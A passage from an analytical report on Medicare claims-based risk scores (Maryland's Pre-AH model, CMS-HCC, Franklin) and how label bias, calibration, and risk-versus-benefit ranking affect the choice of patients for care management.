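Ruth, the invented patient from the first section, has heart failure (1.504), diabetes (1.142) and two recent emergency visits (1.084 each). If she lived in Maryland, these would together multiply her odds by about 2.0. If a similar woman without them had a monthly risk of 0.45%, Ruth's score would be about 0.9%.

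A large ratio can have little influence on the list. The "other" discharge code applies to about one patient in a thousand. Hypertension applies to three quarters of patients, so it mainly separates the healthiest from everyone else.

The model treats people who see no primary care provider oddly. They get 0 on the index in the table, the same value as patients who always see one provider, and a low value lowers the score. Hilltop also records the gap between their visits as 365 days, and longer gaps lower the score. This may be right on average, since many people who skip the doctor are well, but it also lowers the score of someone who is ill and has stopped going.

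Race is also an input. The model multiplies a patient's odds by 1.318 if the record lists the patient as Black and by 1.262 if it lists the patient as Hispanic, compared with patients recorded as white, Asian, Native American or other, who have no separate weights. If a white patient has a monthly risk of 1%, a Black patient with identical values on every other input has a score of 1.31% and ranks above her. The effect is about as large as being 13 years older. These weights mean that Black and Hispanic patients had more avoidable events in the past data than their other inputs would predict. The Hilltop Institute's *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) reports that its researchers tested the model and found no meaningful race or sex bias.

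Missing race data can change a patient's score more than race itself does. Race is recorded as "unknown" for 1.4% of Primary Care Program patients and 6.9% of others in Traditional Medicare. In the Primary Care Program version of the model, that entry multiplies a patient's predicted odds by 0.575, so a Black patient whose race is missing gets less than half the odds the model would give if it were recorded. In 2025 Hilltop began to supplement Medicare's race data with records from the state's health information exchange and its insurance marketplace.

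### How many events the top-ranked patients have

Hilltop judges the model mainly by the share of next month's avoidable events that occur among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, which is one point on the concentration curve. A share near 10% would mean the model had no predictive value, according to the Hilltop Institute's *Pre Models Predictive Power* (2024). Hilltop measures this share on the 20% of data held back from training, and again on the scores that practices received.

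| | Primary Care Program | Other Traditional Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly risk, December 2025 | 0.45% | 0.51% |
| Events in the top 10%, held-back data, October 2025 | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Events in the top 10%, six releases from May to October 2025 | 44.8% to 49.6% | 45.3% to 51.8% |
| Events in the top 1%, same six releases | 12.7% to 15.4% | 13.6% to 16.4% |

In live use, the Maryland Department of Health reports medians for the top 10% of 47.7% in the Primary Care Program and 50.1% in the rest of Traditional Medicare. These are a few points below the results on held-back data, probably partly because live scores are somewhat out of date when practices get them. The live figures better indicate what a practice can expect. They have hardly changed since April 2020, when the figure was 48.7%, according to the Hilltop Institute's *New Health Services Research Article Documents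 Accuracy of Hilltop Pre-AH™ Model* (2021).

The model predicts avoidable hospitalizations much better than Medicare's payment score does. The 10% of patients with the highest Pre-AH scores had 45% to 50% of avoidable events, compared with about 30% for the 10% with the highest CMS-HCC scores, according to the Hilltop Institute's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model In Brief* (2020). But the CMS-HCC score is a weak comparison because it is designed to predict a year's spending from older diagnoses. Comparing the model with a simple count of each patient's recent hospital stays would be a harder test.

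If the scores are right on average, about 1,500 of the 340,465 patients in the Primary Care Program have an avoidable event in a given month. Around 730 of them are in the top 10% by score, a group of about 34,000 people, so roughly 2% of that group have an event that month. In the top 1%, about 6% have one. A programme with room for only the top 1% would miss about 86% of the patients who have an event that month. Over a year, more of the high-risk patients would have an event, because their risk tends to stay high.

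A practice's own results may also be worse than the statewide ones. Hilltop's figures are for the riskiest 10% of the whole population, but each practice works down a list of only its own patients. The patient at the top of the list in a healthy suburb may have a lower risk than the fiftieth patient at a practice where many people are ill. If every practice called its own top 10%, they would probably reach fewer of the people who go on to have an event than if they called the riskiest 10% statewide.

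Goetschius and colleagues reject the c-statistic partly because it does not measure calibration. The concentration curve has the same weakness, since it depends only on how patients are ranked. Goetschius and colleagues do not publish a comparison of predicted and observed rates, so a practice cannot tell whether patients with a score of 5% have events 5% of the time. Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing whom to call first. Since 2024, Hilltop has checked whether accuracy differs between demographic groups, but the published performance tables give only overall figures.

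### The reasons shown to care managers

Since January 2020, care managers have seen a short list of "reasons for risk" next to each score. To find them, Hilltop multiplies each of the patient's inputs by its weight and ranks the results. In one invented example, diabetes has a weight of 0.1 and each earlier avoidable hospitalization has a weight of 0.08. For a patient with diabetes and four such hospitalizations, the results are 0.1 and 0.32, so the hospitalizations rank first.

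Hilltop leaves out anything that clinical care cannot change, such as the average income in the patient's area, and anything without a statistically significant link to higher risk. It also reversed some inputs so that they could appear as reasons. For example, the model records the absence of a flu or pneumonia vaccination, because a care manager can arrange one.

Hilltop and the health department both warn against reading these reasons as causes. A condition can raise the score because it causes hospital stays or because it tends to occur alongside something else that does. Malnutrition and a past case of sepsis lower the score, with odds ratios of 0.896 and 0.932, but neither plausibly protects people from hospitalization. Use of medical equipment at home is associated with 20% higher odds, but removing equipment such as oxygen would not make a patient safer.

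Care managers also see what share of the listed reasons comes from each type of input. These shares leave out age, income and everything else that Hilltop excluded from the list, so a 50% share for conditions does not mean that half of the patient's risk comes from her conditions. The reasons are probably most useful as a prompt for the first conversation. For example, a nurse who sees heart failure and no vaccination listed can ask the patient about both.

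### Late claims and missing test results

Medicare claims reach Hilltop more than a month after the care they record. The claims that arrive in late October cover care only through mid-September. Hilltop uses them to predict events in October, and practices get the scores in mid-November. By then October is over, and the scores don't reflect anything that happened to the patient in the past two months.

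Hilltop argues that the delay does little harm. Scores in one month have a correlation of 0.97 with scores in the next, and in Hilltop's internal tests, one-month predictions worked about as well over two months as predictions made for two months. The delay is also much shorter than for final CMS-HCC scores. But the correlation, calculated across 340,000 people, mostly reflects the many whose health is stable. The delay matters more for someone who has just had a first heart attack, and the correlation is weak evidence about such cases.

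A few people on each list have already died, and they tend to have high scores. Hilltop removes them before it measures accuracy, since they can no longer have an event. Practices can find out about deaths from other sources.

Claims also contain no blood pressure readings or laboratory results, which UW Health's model could take from electronic health records. The Maryland model includes the number of a patient's HbA1c tests, which measure average blood sugar, but not their results. So two patients with diabetes, one well controlled and one not, could have the same score until a doctor codes a complication. Goetschius and colleagues expect clinical data to improve the predictions, though they cite research on heart failure patients in which the gain was fairly modest.

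The neighbourhood data describe the average resident of an area, and Hilltop updates them only occasionally. They also seem to contain labelling errors. In the summary statistics, the areas where Primary Care Program patients live are on average 69% Native American, although only 0.2% of the patients are. That input is not among the 73 in the main version, so it should not affect those patients' scores. Outsiders could find the error only because Hilltop published the documentation.

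### Risk as a stand-in for benefit

Hilltop argues for calling the highest-scored patients first on the grounds that care management should go to the people who would gain most from it. It defines the gain as avoiding an event and assumes that the people most likely to have an event are also likely to gain the most. The Maryland Department of Health's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2026) also links risk to benefit, presenting the score as a way to direct scarce help to those who will benefit most.

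The choice of label gives the assumption some support, because good outpatient care can prevent a larger share of these events than of hospital stays in general. But the model is trained only on who has events, not on whose events a care manager prevented, and the patients at highest risk may be too ill for a monthly call to help much. The Hilltop Institute's own documentation has also cited contrary evidence since its first edition, *Maryland Primary Care Program (MDPCP) Pre-AH Risk Score Specifications and Codebook* (2019). In that research, care coordination for high-risk patients reduced avoidable hospital stays in Medicaid but not in Medicare.

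## How accurately claims-based scores find future high-need beneficiaries

Most evidence on the accuracy of risk scores comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers fit a model to old claims, use it to predict what happened to people afterwards, and compare the predictions with the records. The Maryland team did this for hospital events one month ahead. Medicare's CMS-HCC score covers a longer period, using one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. The Oregon and Maryland researchers used it as a benchmark, as do the developers of newer models.

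### From diagnosis codes to a CMS-HCC score

HCC stands for hierarchical condition category. Doctors and hospitals record illness with about 74,000 diagnosis codes, which CMS sorts into 266 categories. Only 115 of these count towards the score, and they cover about a tenth of the codes, according to CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024). CMS leaves out vague symptoms, minor problems such as muscle strain, and illnesses that treatment usually cures, such as appendicitis. It also leaves out conditions that doctors diagnose or code inconsistently, such as osteoarthritis.

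Related categories form a hierarchy in which only the most severe counts, so a man with codes for both a heart attack and angina gets the weight for the heart attack alone. The score adds together the weights for unrelated conditions. It also adds an extra amount for some pairs, such as diabetes and heart failure, because people with both cost more than the sum of the two weights would predict.

The weights come from a linear regression on people in Traditional Medicare. CMS fits separate weights for people in long-term institutional care, for new enrollees, and for six groups living in the community, which it defines by age or disability and by Medicaid status.

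Helen is an invented beneficiary. She is 67, lives at home, does not have Medicaid, and has type 2 diabetes but no other condition that counts toward her risk score. Banner Health Network lists the diabetes weight for someone like her as 0.166. The dollar amounts below use the 2024 base of $12,963 from *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg et al., 2026).

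| Part of Helen's score | Weight | Weight × $12,963 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 65 to 69, no Medicaid | 0.330 | $4,278 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | $2,152 |
| Total | 0.496 | $6,430 |

The average beneficiary has a score of 1.0, so the model predicts that Helen's care will cost about half the average. If she had full Medicaid benefits, her age and sex alone would add 0.435 to her score instead of 0.330.

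Before paying a plan, CMS divides the score by a factor that keeps the average near 1.0. It then subtracts 5.9% because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in Traditional Medicare do. With the 2027 figures in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), Helen's score of 0.496 becomes about 0.433.

### How much individual spending the score explains

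The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in people's spending that a model's predictions account for. A model that gave everyone the average would have an R² of 0, and a perfect one would have an R² of 1. CMS gives the history:

| Payment years | What the model used | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | Demographic information only | 0.008 |
| 2000 to 2003 | Demographics and the most serious main diagnosis from a hospital stay | 0.055 |
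| 2004 to 2006 | Demographics and diagnoses from hospitals and doctors | 0.098 |
| From 2024, people aged 65 and over without Medicaid | The same kinds of data, with revised categories | 0.136 |

CMS calculated these figures on different samples, so small differences mean little. The current model's R² ranges from 0.116 to 0.189 across the six community groups.

More than 80% of the variation in individual spending is therefore unexplained. This matters less for payment, where individual errors can balance out. CMS judges the model mainly by predictive ratios, which divide a group's predicted spending by its actual spending. It considers a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 accurate. The CMS report quotes the American Academy of Actuaries as saying that predicting individual spending is "both impossible and unnecessary" for insurance.

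R² also understates how well the score ranks people. It squares each error, so one error of $200,000 counts as much as 10,000 errors of $2,000. A few people with unexpected and very expensive illnesses can keep R² low even if the score ranks most of the others in roughly the right order.

### Why a payment score makes a poor call list

Some of the rules that make the CMS-HCC score suitable for payment make it worse for choosing patients. For example, CMS gives the diabetes categories the same weight regardless of complications, according to a guide to the current model from GuideWell, a health insurance group. A nurse with one free place would want to distinguish Helen, whose diabetes is well controlled, from a woman whose diabetes had caused a severe acute complication, but both would get 0.166 for diabetes.

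The score also doesn't depend on where a diagnosis was recorded or how often it appears. A heart failure code from a routine appointment counts as much as the same code from an emergency admission. CMS has good reasons for this, since a formula that paid more for each hospital stay or repeated code would reward plans for producing them. But recent hospital use is one of the more useful facts for a care manager, and it raises scores considerably in Maryland's model. A programme that uses a score only to choose patients has much less reason to exclude it.

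For many people, the score contains almost no health information. In CMS's standard segment, which covers older people living in the community without Medicaid or kidney failure, 47% have no diagnosis that counts toward the score. Shenfeld and colleagues report that these people account for nearly a quarter of Medicare spending. The model predicts their costs from age and sex alone, so all the 67-year-old women among them get the same score. It overpredicts this group's costs by 46% on average, but underpredicts costs for people who are frail or have seven or more counted conditions, who are likely candidates for care management.

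The CMS-HCC score is much better than choosing at random, and in the Oregon comparison it identified more of the patients who were later hospitalized than the practices' own ratings did. A practice with nothing better could reasonably start with it, as long as someone also checks recent admissions.

### How the incentive to record diagnoses changes who looks sick

A plan earns more when it records more diagnoses for the same members. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) distinguishes upcoding, or recording more or worse illness than a person has, from the opposite problem in Traditional Medicare, where records often omit illnesses people have.

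Suppose Helen's neighbour Joan is also 67 and has diabetes, but nobody recorded it this year. Joan's score is 0.330. If her plan searches her old charts and submits the diagnosis, her score rises by half, to 0.496. This isn't upcoding, because the diagnosis is correct. But Joan is no sicker, and she has moved ahead of people on the list whose charts the plan did not search.

Under-recording of diagnoses can keep a sick person off an ACO's care management list. Enache and Rose estimate it by counting how many people with a lasting condition have it recorded again the following year. If 100 people had such a condition recorded last year and only 85 of them have it recorded this year, the other 15 probably still have it. Under-recording also complicates estimates of upcoding, because researchers usually compare diagnoses in Medicare Advantage with those in Traditional Medicare. Missing diagnoses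 in Traditional Medicare make Medicare Advantage plans' coding look more excessive than it is. Enache and Rose tested their method on simulated data, so their results do not measure how much plans actually upcode.

The 5.9% deduction doesn't solve the problem for care management because it lowers everyone's score, including Joan's, by the same proportion. Some plans code much more intensively than others, and staff may search some members' records more thoroughly. A list based on counted diagnoses therefore partly ranks people by how closely someone has examined their charts.

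### The score after the reform proposals of autumn 2026

In January 2026 CMS proposed refitting the model to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. In April it postponed the change to give plans more time to adjust to the current version. The 2027 scores will still use weights estimated from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). CMS acknowledges that accuracy declines as a model ages, but it found that the R² and predictive ratios of the two versions were similar. Newer data alone would probably not have made the score much better at identifying individuals.

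The abandoned version also shows how prices can affect a score trained on spending. It would have raised the weights for skin conditions by 42.9%, largely because Medicare was spending heavily on skin substitutes, products used to cover wounds. When CMS cut the price of these products by 90% in its calculations, the increase fell to 9.5%. If a programme had used the new weights to choose patients, people with skin conditions would have moved up the list partly because of the price of skin substitutes in 2024.

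From 2027, CMS will no longer count a diagnosis that a plan finds by reviewing charts when calculating risk scores if the plan cannot link it to a particular visit, except for members who have moved from one Medicare Advantage organization to another. CMS expects this to reduce payments by 1.53% on average. It also expects plans' average scores to rise by 2.50% because of the underlying coding trend, so plans' members will probably continue to look sicker in their records.

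On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed changes to its Medicare Advantage audits, which look for diagnoses that medical records do not support. CMS estimates that the changes could recover about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. If the audits discouraged plans from submitting unsupported diagnoses, fewer healthy people would have high scores, but the weights used to calculate the scores would not change.

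A second proposal, published four days later, would cut payments to plans by $107 billion over ten years. The changes that *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes are to plans' quality ratings and bonuses rather than the risk score. A more basic redesign also has supporters. The Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in September, argues that the system was designed around the data and technology of two decades ago. For now, anyone who ranks patients by CMS-HCC score relies on links between illness and spending from before the COVID-19 pandemic.

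### Franklin: a newer model with the same data

The Society of Actuaries published comparisons of commercial claims-based scores in 2007 and 2016, but it tested the scores on people with employer insurance, so the results are weak evidence of how well they work in Medicare. Franklin, the model that Shenfeld and colleagues published in March 2026, allows a more direct test of what machine learning can add, because it uses the same inputs as the CMS-HCC score and, like that score, predicts the next year's spending.

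Franklin groups diagnoses using patterns in the data rather than categories written by experts. The researchers first turned each diagnosis code into 50 numbers, based on which codes tend to occur in the same people, so that similar illnesses have similar numbers. They then grouped the codes into 250 clusters and measured how closely each person's diagnoses matched each cluster. Finally, they used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. The trees let the effect of a diagnosis depend on a person's other diagnoses.

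The sample included 4,176,666 people in Traditional Medicare, with diagnoses from 2018 and costs from 2019. The researchers built the model on part of the sample and compared it with the CMS-HCC score on about 850,000 people whose records they had held back:

| Measure | CMS-HCC score | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the logarithm of cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| R² for cost in dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
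| Average error | $7,409 | $7,223 |
| Rank correlation, everyone | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation, people with no counted condition | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Rank correlation, people with two or more | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Share of the cheapest fifth identified | 35% | 60% |
| Share of the costliest fifth identified | 44% | 47% |

The rank correlation measures how closely people's ranking by predicted cost matches their ranking by actual cost. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

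Shenfeld and colleagues describe Franklin as three times more accurate, based on the logarithmic measure in the first row. In dollars, its average error is only 2.5% smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between $100 and $1,000 is as large as the gap between $10,000 and $100,000, so distinguishing people who cost almost nothing from people who cost a little improves the result considerably. Making that distinction is valuable for payment, because a plan can profit by attracting people who cost less than the formula predicts.

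The last row of the table is the most relevant to care management. Among 1,000 people, 200 are in the costliest fifth. If a programme chose the 200 people with the highest CMS-HCC scores, it would find 88 of the costliest 200. With Franklin scores it would find 94, so it would miss more than half with either model. Most programmes have a harder task than this, because the costliest fifth began at just $6,845 a year and a typical programme has places for only 1% to 3% of its patients. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted costs, actual costs varied about as much with either model.

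Some of Franklin's gain comes from dropping rules that CMS adopted on purpose. Franklin uses nearly all diagnosis codes, including discretionary ones, and lets a diagnosis lower the predicted cost. CMS forbids such negative weights so that doctors have no reason to leave a diagnosis out. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that Franklin's complexity would make it harder for plans to find profitable codes, but they acknowledge that coding could change if Medicare adopted Franklin.

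Franklin also placed larger shares of Black and Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs (15.8% and 22.9%) than the CMS-HCC score did (10.1% and 12.2%). Franklin's figures were close to the actual shares in the lowest-cost tenth, which were 16.0% and 23.1%. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that spending on racial and ethnic minorities is lower than on white people with similar clinical risk. A programme that equated low predicted cost with low need could therefore treat these groups less fairly by switching to the more accurate model.

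The study excluded all dually eligible beneficiaries, so it gives no evidence about a group with unusually high spending. Its main analysis also excluded people who died, although including them gave similar results. Shenfeld and colleagues say that retraining Franklin for dually eligible people would be quick, but the retrained model's accuracy for them would need to be tested separately.

### Heart failure patients who stayed out of hospital

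A programme could choose people with a serious illness and recent hospital care instead of using a complex model. Researchers tested this approach with claims for 26 million people in Traditional Medicare who were eligible for assignment to an ACO. They used 2017 records to define three groups of heart failure patients, each a subset of the one before, and counted hospital admissions for any cause in 2018.

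| Group, based on 2017 records | People | Share of all 2018 admissions | People with no admission in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 26 million | 100% | 84% |
| Any heart failure diagnosis on an outpatient bill or hospital stay | 3.6 million | 30% | 68% |
| Two outpatient bills for heart failure 30 days apart, or a hospital stay mainly for it | 1.9 million | 19% | 62% |
| A hospital stay mainly for heart failure | 1.0 million | 13% | 54% |

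Each narrower definition selected people at higher risk, but more than half of even the narrowest group had no admission the next year. That group also included only about 460,000 of the roughly 4.2 million people in the study who had at least one admission in 2018, a false negative rate of roughly 89%.

Patients who had no admission were not necessarily well. The study included people who died during 2018, who made up 21% of the narrowest group. Someone who died at home or in a hospice without an admission would be among the 54%, and might have needed a great deal of help. Other patients may have stayed out of hospital because they already had good care. The figures are better evidence of how many admissions a programme could hope to prevent than of how many people needed support.

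The average cost of the narrowest group also fell from $46,440 in 2017 to $27,037 in 2018. Most of these people were not in any trial, so a programme that enrolled them at the start of 2018 could easily have appeared to cause a fall that would have happened anyway.

### What diagnoses leave out

Diagnoses do not fully capture frailty, so CMS can adjust Medicare payments to two types of organisation that serve many frail people: the Program of All-Inclusive Care for the Elderly (PACE) and a kind of Medicare Advantage plan for dually eligible people. The adjustment is based on a survey of members' difficulty with everyday activities such as bathing and dressing. CMS describes it as covering spending that diagnoses do not explain among people with functional impairments.

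The adjustment raises or lowers payment for the organisation as a whole, so it cannot be used to identify which member needs a call. Surveys can also miss the people they are meant to find. PACE organisations told CMS that many of them had low response rates, and that rates were even lower among participants with dementia.

Clinical records could supply other missing facts. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest adding laboratory results, prescriptions and past use of care to help identify high-risk patients. They did not test this, and the heart failure research cited in Maryland's documentation found a fairly modest gain from clinical data. More elaborate algorithms may not help much either, since Shenfeld and colleagues find little evidence that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, does better than tree-based methods like Franklin's on claims and similar administrative data.

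The choice of inputs and target may matter more than the algorithm. Maryland's Pre-AH model is an ordinary logistic regression, yet its lead over the CMS-HCC score in finding avoidable hospital events is much larger than Franklin's lead of three percentage points among the costliest fifth. The Maryland model had advantages that Franklin lacked. It used past hospital visits and prescriptions, updated its scores every month and was trained on avoidable hospital events. However, the two comparisons used different outcomes and populations, so they cannot prove that inputs and target matter more.

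Chance also limits how accurate the scores can be. Hospital admissions drive much of the spending among the most expensive beneficiaries, and only some of the people with the same diagnoses are admitted in a given year. Suppose 100 people each have a true admission risk of 30%. A perfectly calibrated model would give all of them a score of 30%, and about 30 would be admitted, but nothing in their records would show which 30. New information can sometimes distinguish people within such a group, for example by showing that ten of them have just stopped taking their medicines. A care manager can use that information only if it arrives before those ten are admitted.

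## Why predicted cost, need and benefit rank people differently

Even with a model that predicted next year's spending perfectly, a program could choose the wrong people for care management. The model would rank people by how much Medicare will spend on them, which can differ from how much care they need and how much a care manager could help them.

### How equal costs can hide unequal need

Suppose researchers could measure each person's need for care in units that cost $1 to provide. Then:

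cost = need × share of need that becomes paid care

The share of need that turns into cost falls below 1 when people go without care, perhaps because they have no transport or do not trust the local hospital. Suppose the share is 1.0 in one group and 0.8 in another, and a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. People in the first group qualify with a need of 10,000 units, while those in the second qualify only once their need reaches 12,500 units, because 12,500 × 0.8 = 10,000.

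Walter and Rosa are invented patients on either side of that cut-off:

| | Need | Share that becomes paid care | Cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 10,500 | 1.0 | $10,500 | Yes |
| Rosa | 12,000 | 0.8 | $9,600 | No |

The programme selects Walter even though Rosa needs more care. Everyone with a score of $10,000 goes on to cost $10,000, whichever group they belong to, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, and an auditor who compared predicted with actual spending in each group would find no error. But at any given score, people in Rosa's group have 25% more need, and predicting cost more accurately would not close that gap.

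This is label bias. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that it is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The 2019 audit of a commercial care-management score found this pattern between Black and white patients.

The formula is a simplification because the share varies by person and by type of care. Also, someone who cannot see a family doctor may end up in an emergency department, which costs more. Determining how large the error is in a real programme, or even which group it favours, requires data.

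### When more data makes the list worse

Adding inputs to a model can make it worse when the label is a biased proxy for the real target, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Developers often include every input they have because they assume extra information cannot hurt.

Suppose two women each cost Medicare $8,000 last year, and one of them lives in a town with few doctors. She was probably sicker than the other woman, because people there usually have to be sicker to receive $8,000 of care. But people in her town usually cost less, so a model that uses location will predict lower spending for her next year. That prediction may well be accurate, but it will rank her lower for care management even though she is probably the sicker of the two.

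Their rule is to compare people who are alike on all the other inputs. If an input goes with a higher label but a lower true outcome among those people, or the reverse, the model will usually predict the true outcome better without it. The simple version of the proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more inputs help, as is usually advised.

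Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the patient records from the 2019 audit. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

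The test removed past costs and demographics together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. It also does not mean that a model should always leave out race, because the effect of an input depends on the label. In Maryland's model, which predicts avoidable hospital events, race raises the scores of Black patients, so removing it would move them down the list.

### Risk and benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would not tell a programme whom it can help. Frank and Irene are two more invented patients, and the outcome is a hospital stay in the coming year:

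| | Risk without care management | Proportion by which it cuts the risk | Risk with care management | Stays avoided per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% | One twentieth | 57% | 3 |
| Irene | 25% | Three tenths | 17.5% | 7.5 |

Frank has advanced heart failure and already sees a specialist every week. Irene keeps mixing up her medicines, a problem a nurse can fix. A risk score ranks Frank first, but giving Irene a place in care management avoids an average of 0.075 hospital stays, compared with 0.03 for Frank.

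A patient's benefit from care management is their risk multiplied by the proportion of that risk it removes. If that proportion were the same for everyone, ranking patients by risk would also rank them by benefit. The order would stay the same even if the proportion were somewhat lower for high-risk patients. Frank would benefit as much as Irene if care management cut his risk by an eighth.

Like the developers of Maryland's score, health systems generally assume that the neediest patients will benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that this assumption lets health systems predict who will have the greatest needs instead of estimating how much a programme would help each patient, which is harder.

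Some evidence on whether people at higher risk benefit more comes from outside care management. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials of grants for poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. The job-training trial showed no such trend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a programme for unemployed people in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

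These results suggest that choosing by risk is often better than choosing at random but misses much of the variation in benefit. None of the trials involved nurses or Medicare patients, so they provide little evidence of how far this applies to care management.

Frank is also worse off, which is a moral argument for choosing him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* accepts that such reasons can justify ranking by risk. Sharma and Wilder examined how strong the preference for helping people at higher risk would have to be for ranking by risk to come out ahead. Where ranking by benefit worked at all, helping someone at the 75th percentile of risk usually had to be worth at least 4.5 times as much as helping someone at the 25th.

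### Why estimating benefit is a causal problem

A risk model can be trained on ordinary records because they include hospital admissions. No record includes how much a person benefited from care management, because if a beneficiary has a care manager and stays out of hospital, nobody can observe what would have happened without one.

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the programme and Y(0) for the outcome without it. A risk score estimates the average of Y(0) among people with the same characteristics. A benefit score estimates the average of Y(0) − Y(1) among those people, but each person's record contains at most one of these two outcomes.

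The missing outcome has to be estimated from other people who are similar in every way that affects it. Patients who accept a nurse's call may be more organised or have more family support than those who refuse, and might have done better anyway. Patients' own earlier costs are also a poor comparison because costs tend to fall after an expensive year, as they did among the heart failure patients described above.

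Random assignment solves the problem by making the two groups alike on average. Without it, researchers must construct a comparison. Smith and colleagues matched each enrolled patient with up to four similar patients who had not enrolled. In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson (2018) used a control population of 14,839 people to estimate what each patient in North Carolina's Medicaid programme would otherwise have cost. Both methods can produce wrong estimates if the groups differ in something the records leave out.

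Estimating benefit also takes a lot of data. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 460 patients like Irene per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 25% to 17.5%, and about 4,200 patients like Frank per arm to have the same chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 57%. Building a benefit score requires such comparisons for many types of patient at once.

Sharma and Wilder compared benefit scores with risk scores in five trials. Benefit scores built from the available data clearly beat risk scores only in the class-size trial. When they gave the model part of the outcome in advance, to imitate a very good benefit score, it beat risk scores in all five. This helps explain why programmes still use risk scores. Ranking by benefit would be better if they could do it well, but most do not have the data.

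### Three fairness tests that conflict

People often check scores for fairness with one of three tests. Equal calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. Equal false negative rates require the programme to miss the same share of future cases in every group. Equal selection requires it to choose the same share of each group.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 dually eligible people and 1,000 others a risk of either 30% or 5%, and each score is right on average in both groups. Among the dually eligible, 400 people have the higher score. Of these, 120 have the outcome, as do 30 of the 600 with the lower score. In the other group, 200 people have the higher score. Of these, 60 have the outcome, as do 40 of the 800 with the lower score. The outcome is more common among the dually eligible, at 15% compared with 10%.

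The programme has 600 places and could fill them in three ways:

| Rule | Dually eligible people chosen | Others chosen | Cases found | False negative rate, dually eligible | False negative rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 400 | 200 | 180 | 20% | 40% |
| Equal selection | 300 | 300 | 155 | 40% | 35% |
| Equal false negative rates | 320 | 280 | 160 | 36% | 36% |

Selecting the people with the highest scores finds the most cases, but it fails the other two fairness tests even though the score is calibrated. Equalising the false negative rates means replacing 80 dually eligible people who have a 30% risk with 80 people who are not dually eligible and have a 5% risk, so the group with more illness loses places.

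Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a risk score can meet three conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The first condition is calibration. The second is that people who will have the outcome have the same average score in each group, which is a version of equal false negative rates. The third is that people who will not have the outcome have the same average score in each group, which is a version of equal false positive rates.

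The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the outcome, *y* the average score of those people and *x* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is 15% in one and 10% in the other, the only solution is perfect prediction (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). In the example, future cases average a score of 25% among the dually eligible and 20% among the others. Neither a better algorithm nor a doctor ranking patients by hand could remove the conflict without predicting perfectly.

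*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, shows the same problem in real data on lung cancer screening. When people with an estimated risk above 2% were selected for screening, the false negative rate was 10% for Black people and 44% for Hispanic people. Bringing every group to about 15% would mean raising the cut-off to 2.3% for Black people and lowering it to 1.1% for Hispanic people. Some Black people who would probably benefit from screening would then miss it, and some Hispanic people would have scans that would probably do them more harm than good.

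Care management, unlike screening, has a fixed number of places, so a programme may reasonably give up some efficiency for a more even distribution. The loss of efficiency can be small. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) simulated a $10,000 budget for rides to court. The most efficient plan produced 730 extra court appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides reduced the number of extra appearances only to 710.

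The three tests also don't check whether the label is the right outcome to predict. Walter and Rosa's programme passes the calibration test for cost, and equalising its false negative rates for cost would equalise the share of high-cost people it misses in each group, not the share of people in need. The outcome may also appear more common in one group than another because the groups differ in access to care.

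### Equal predictions and unequal results

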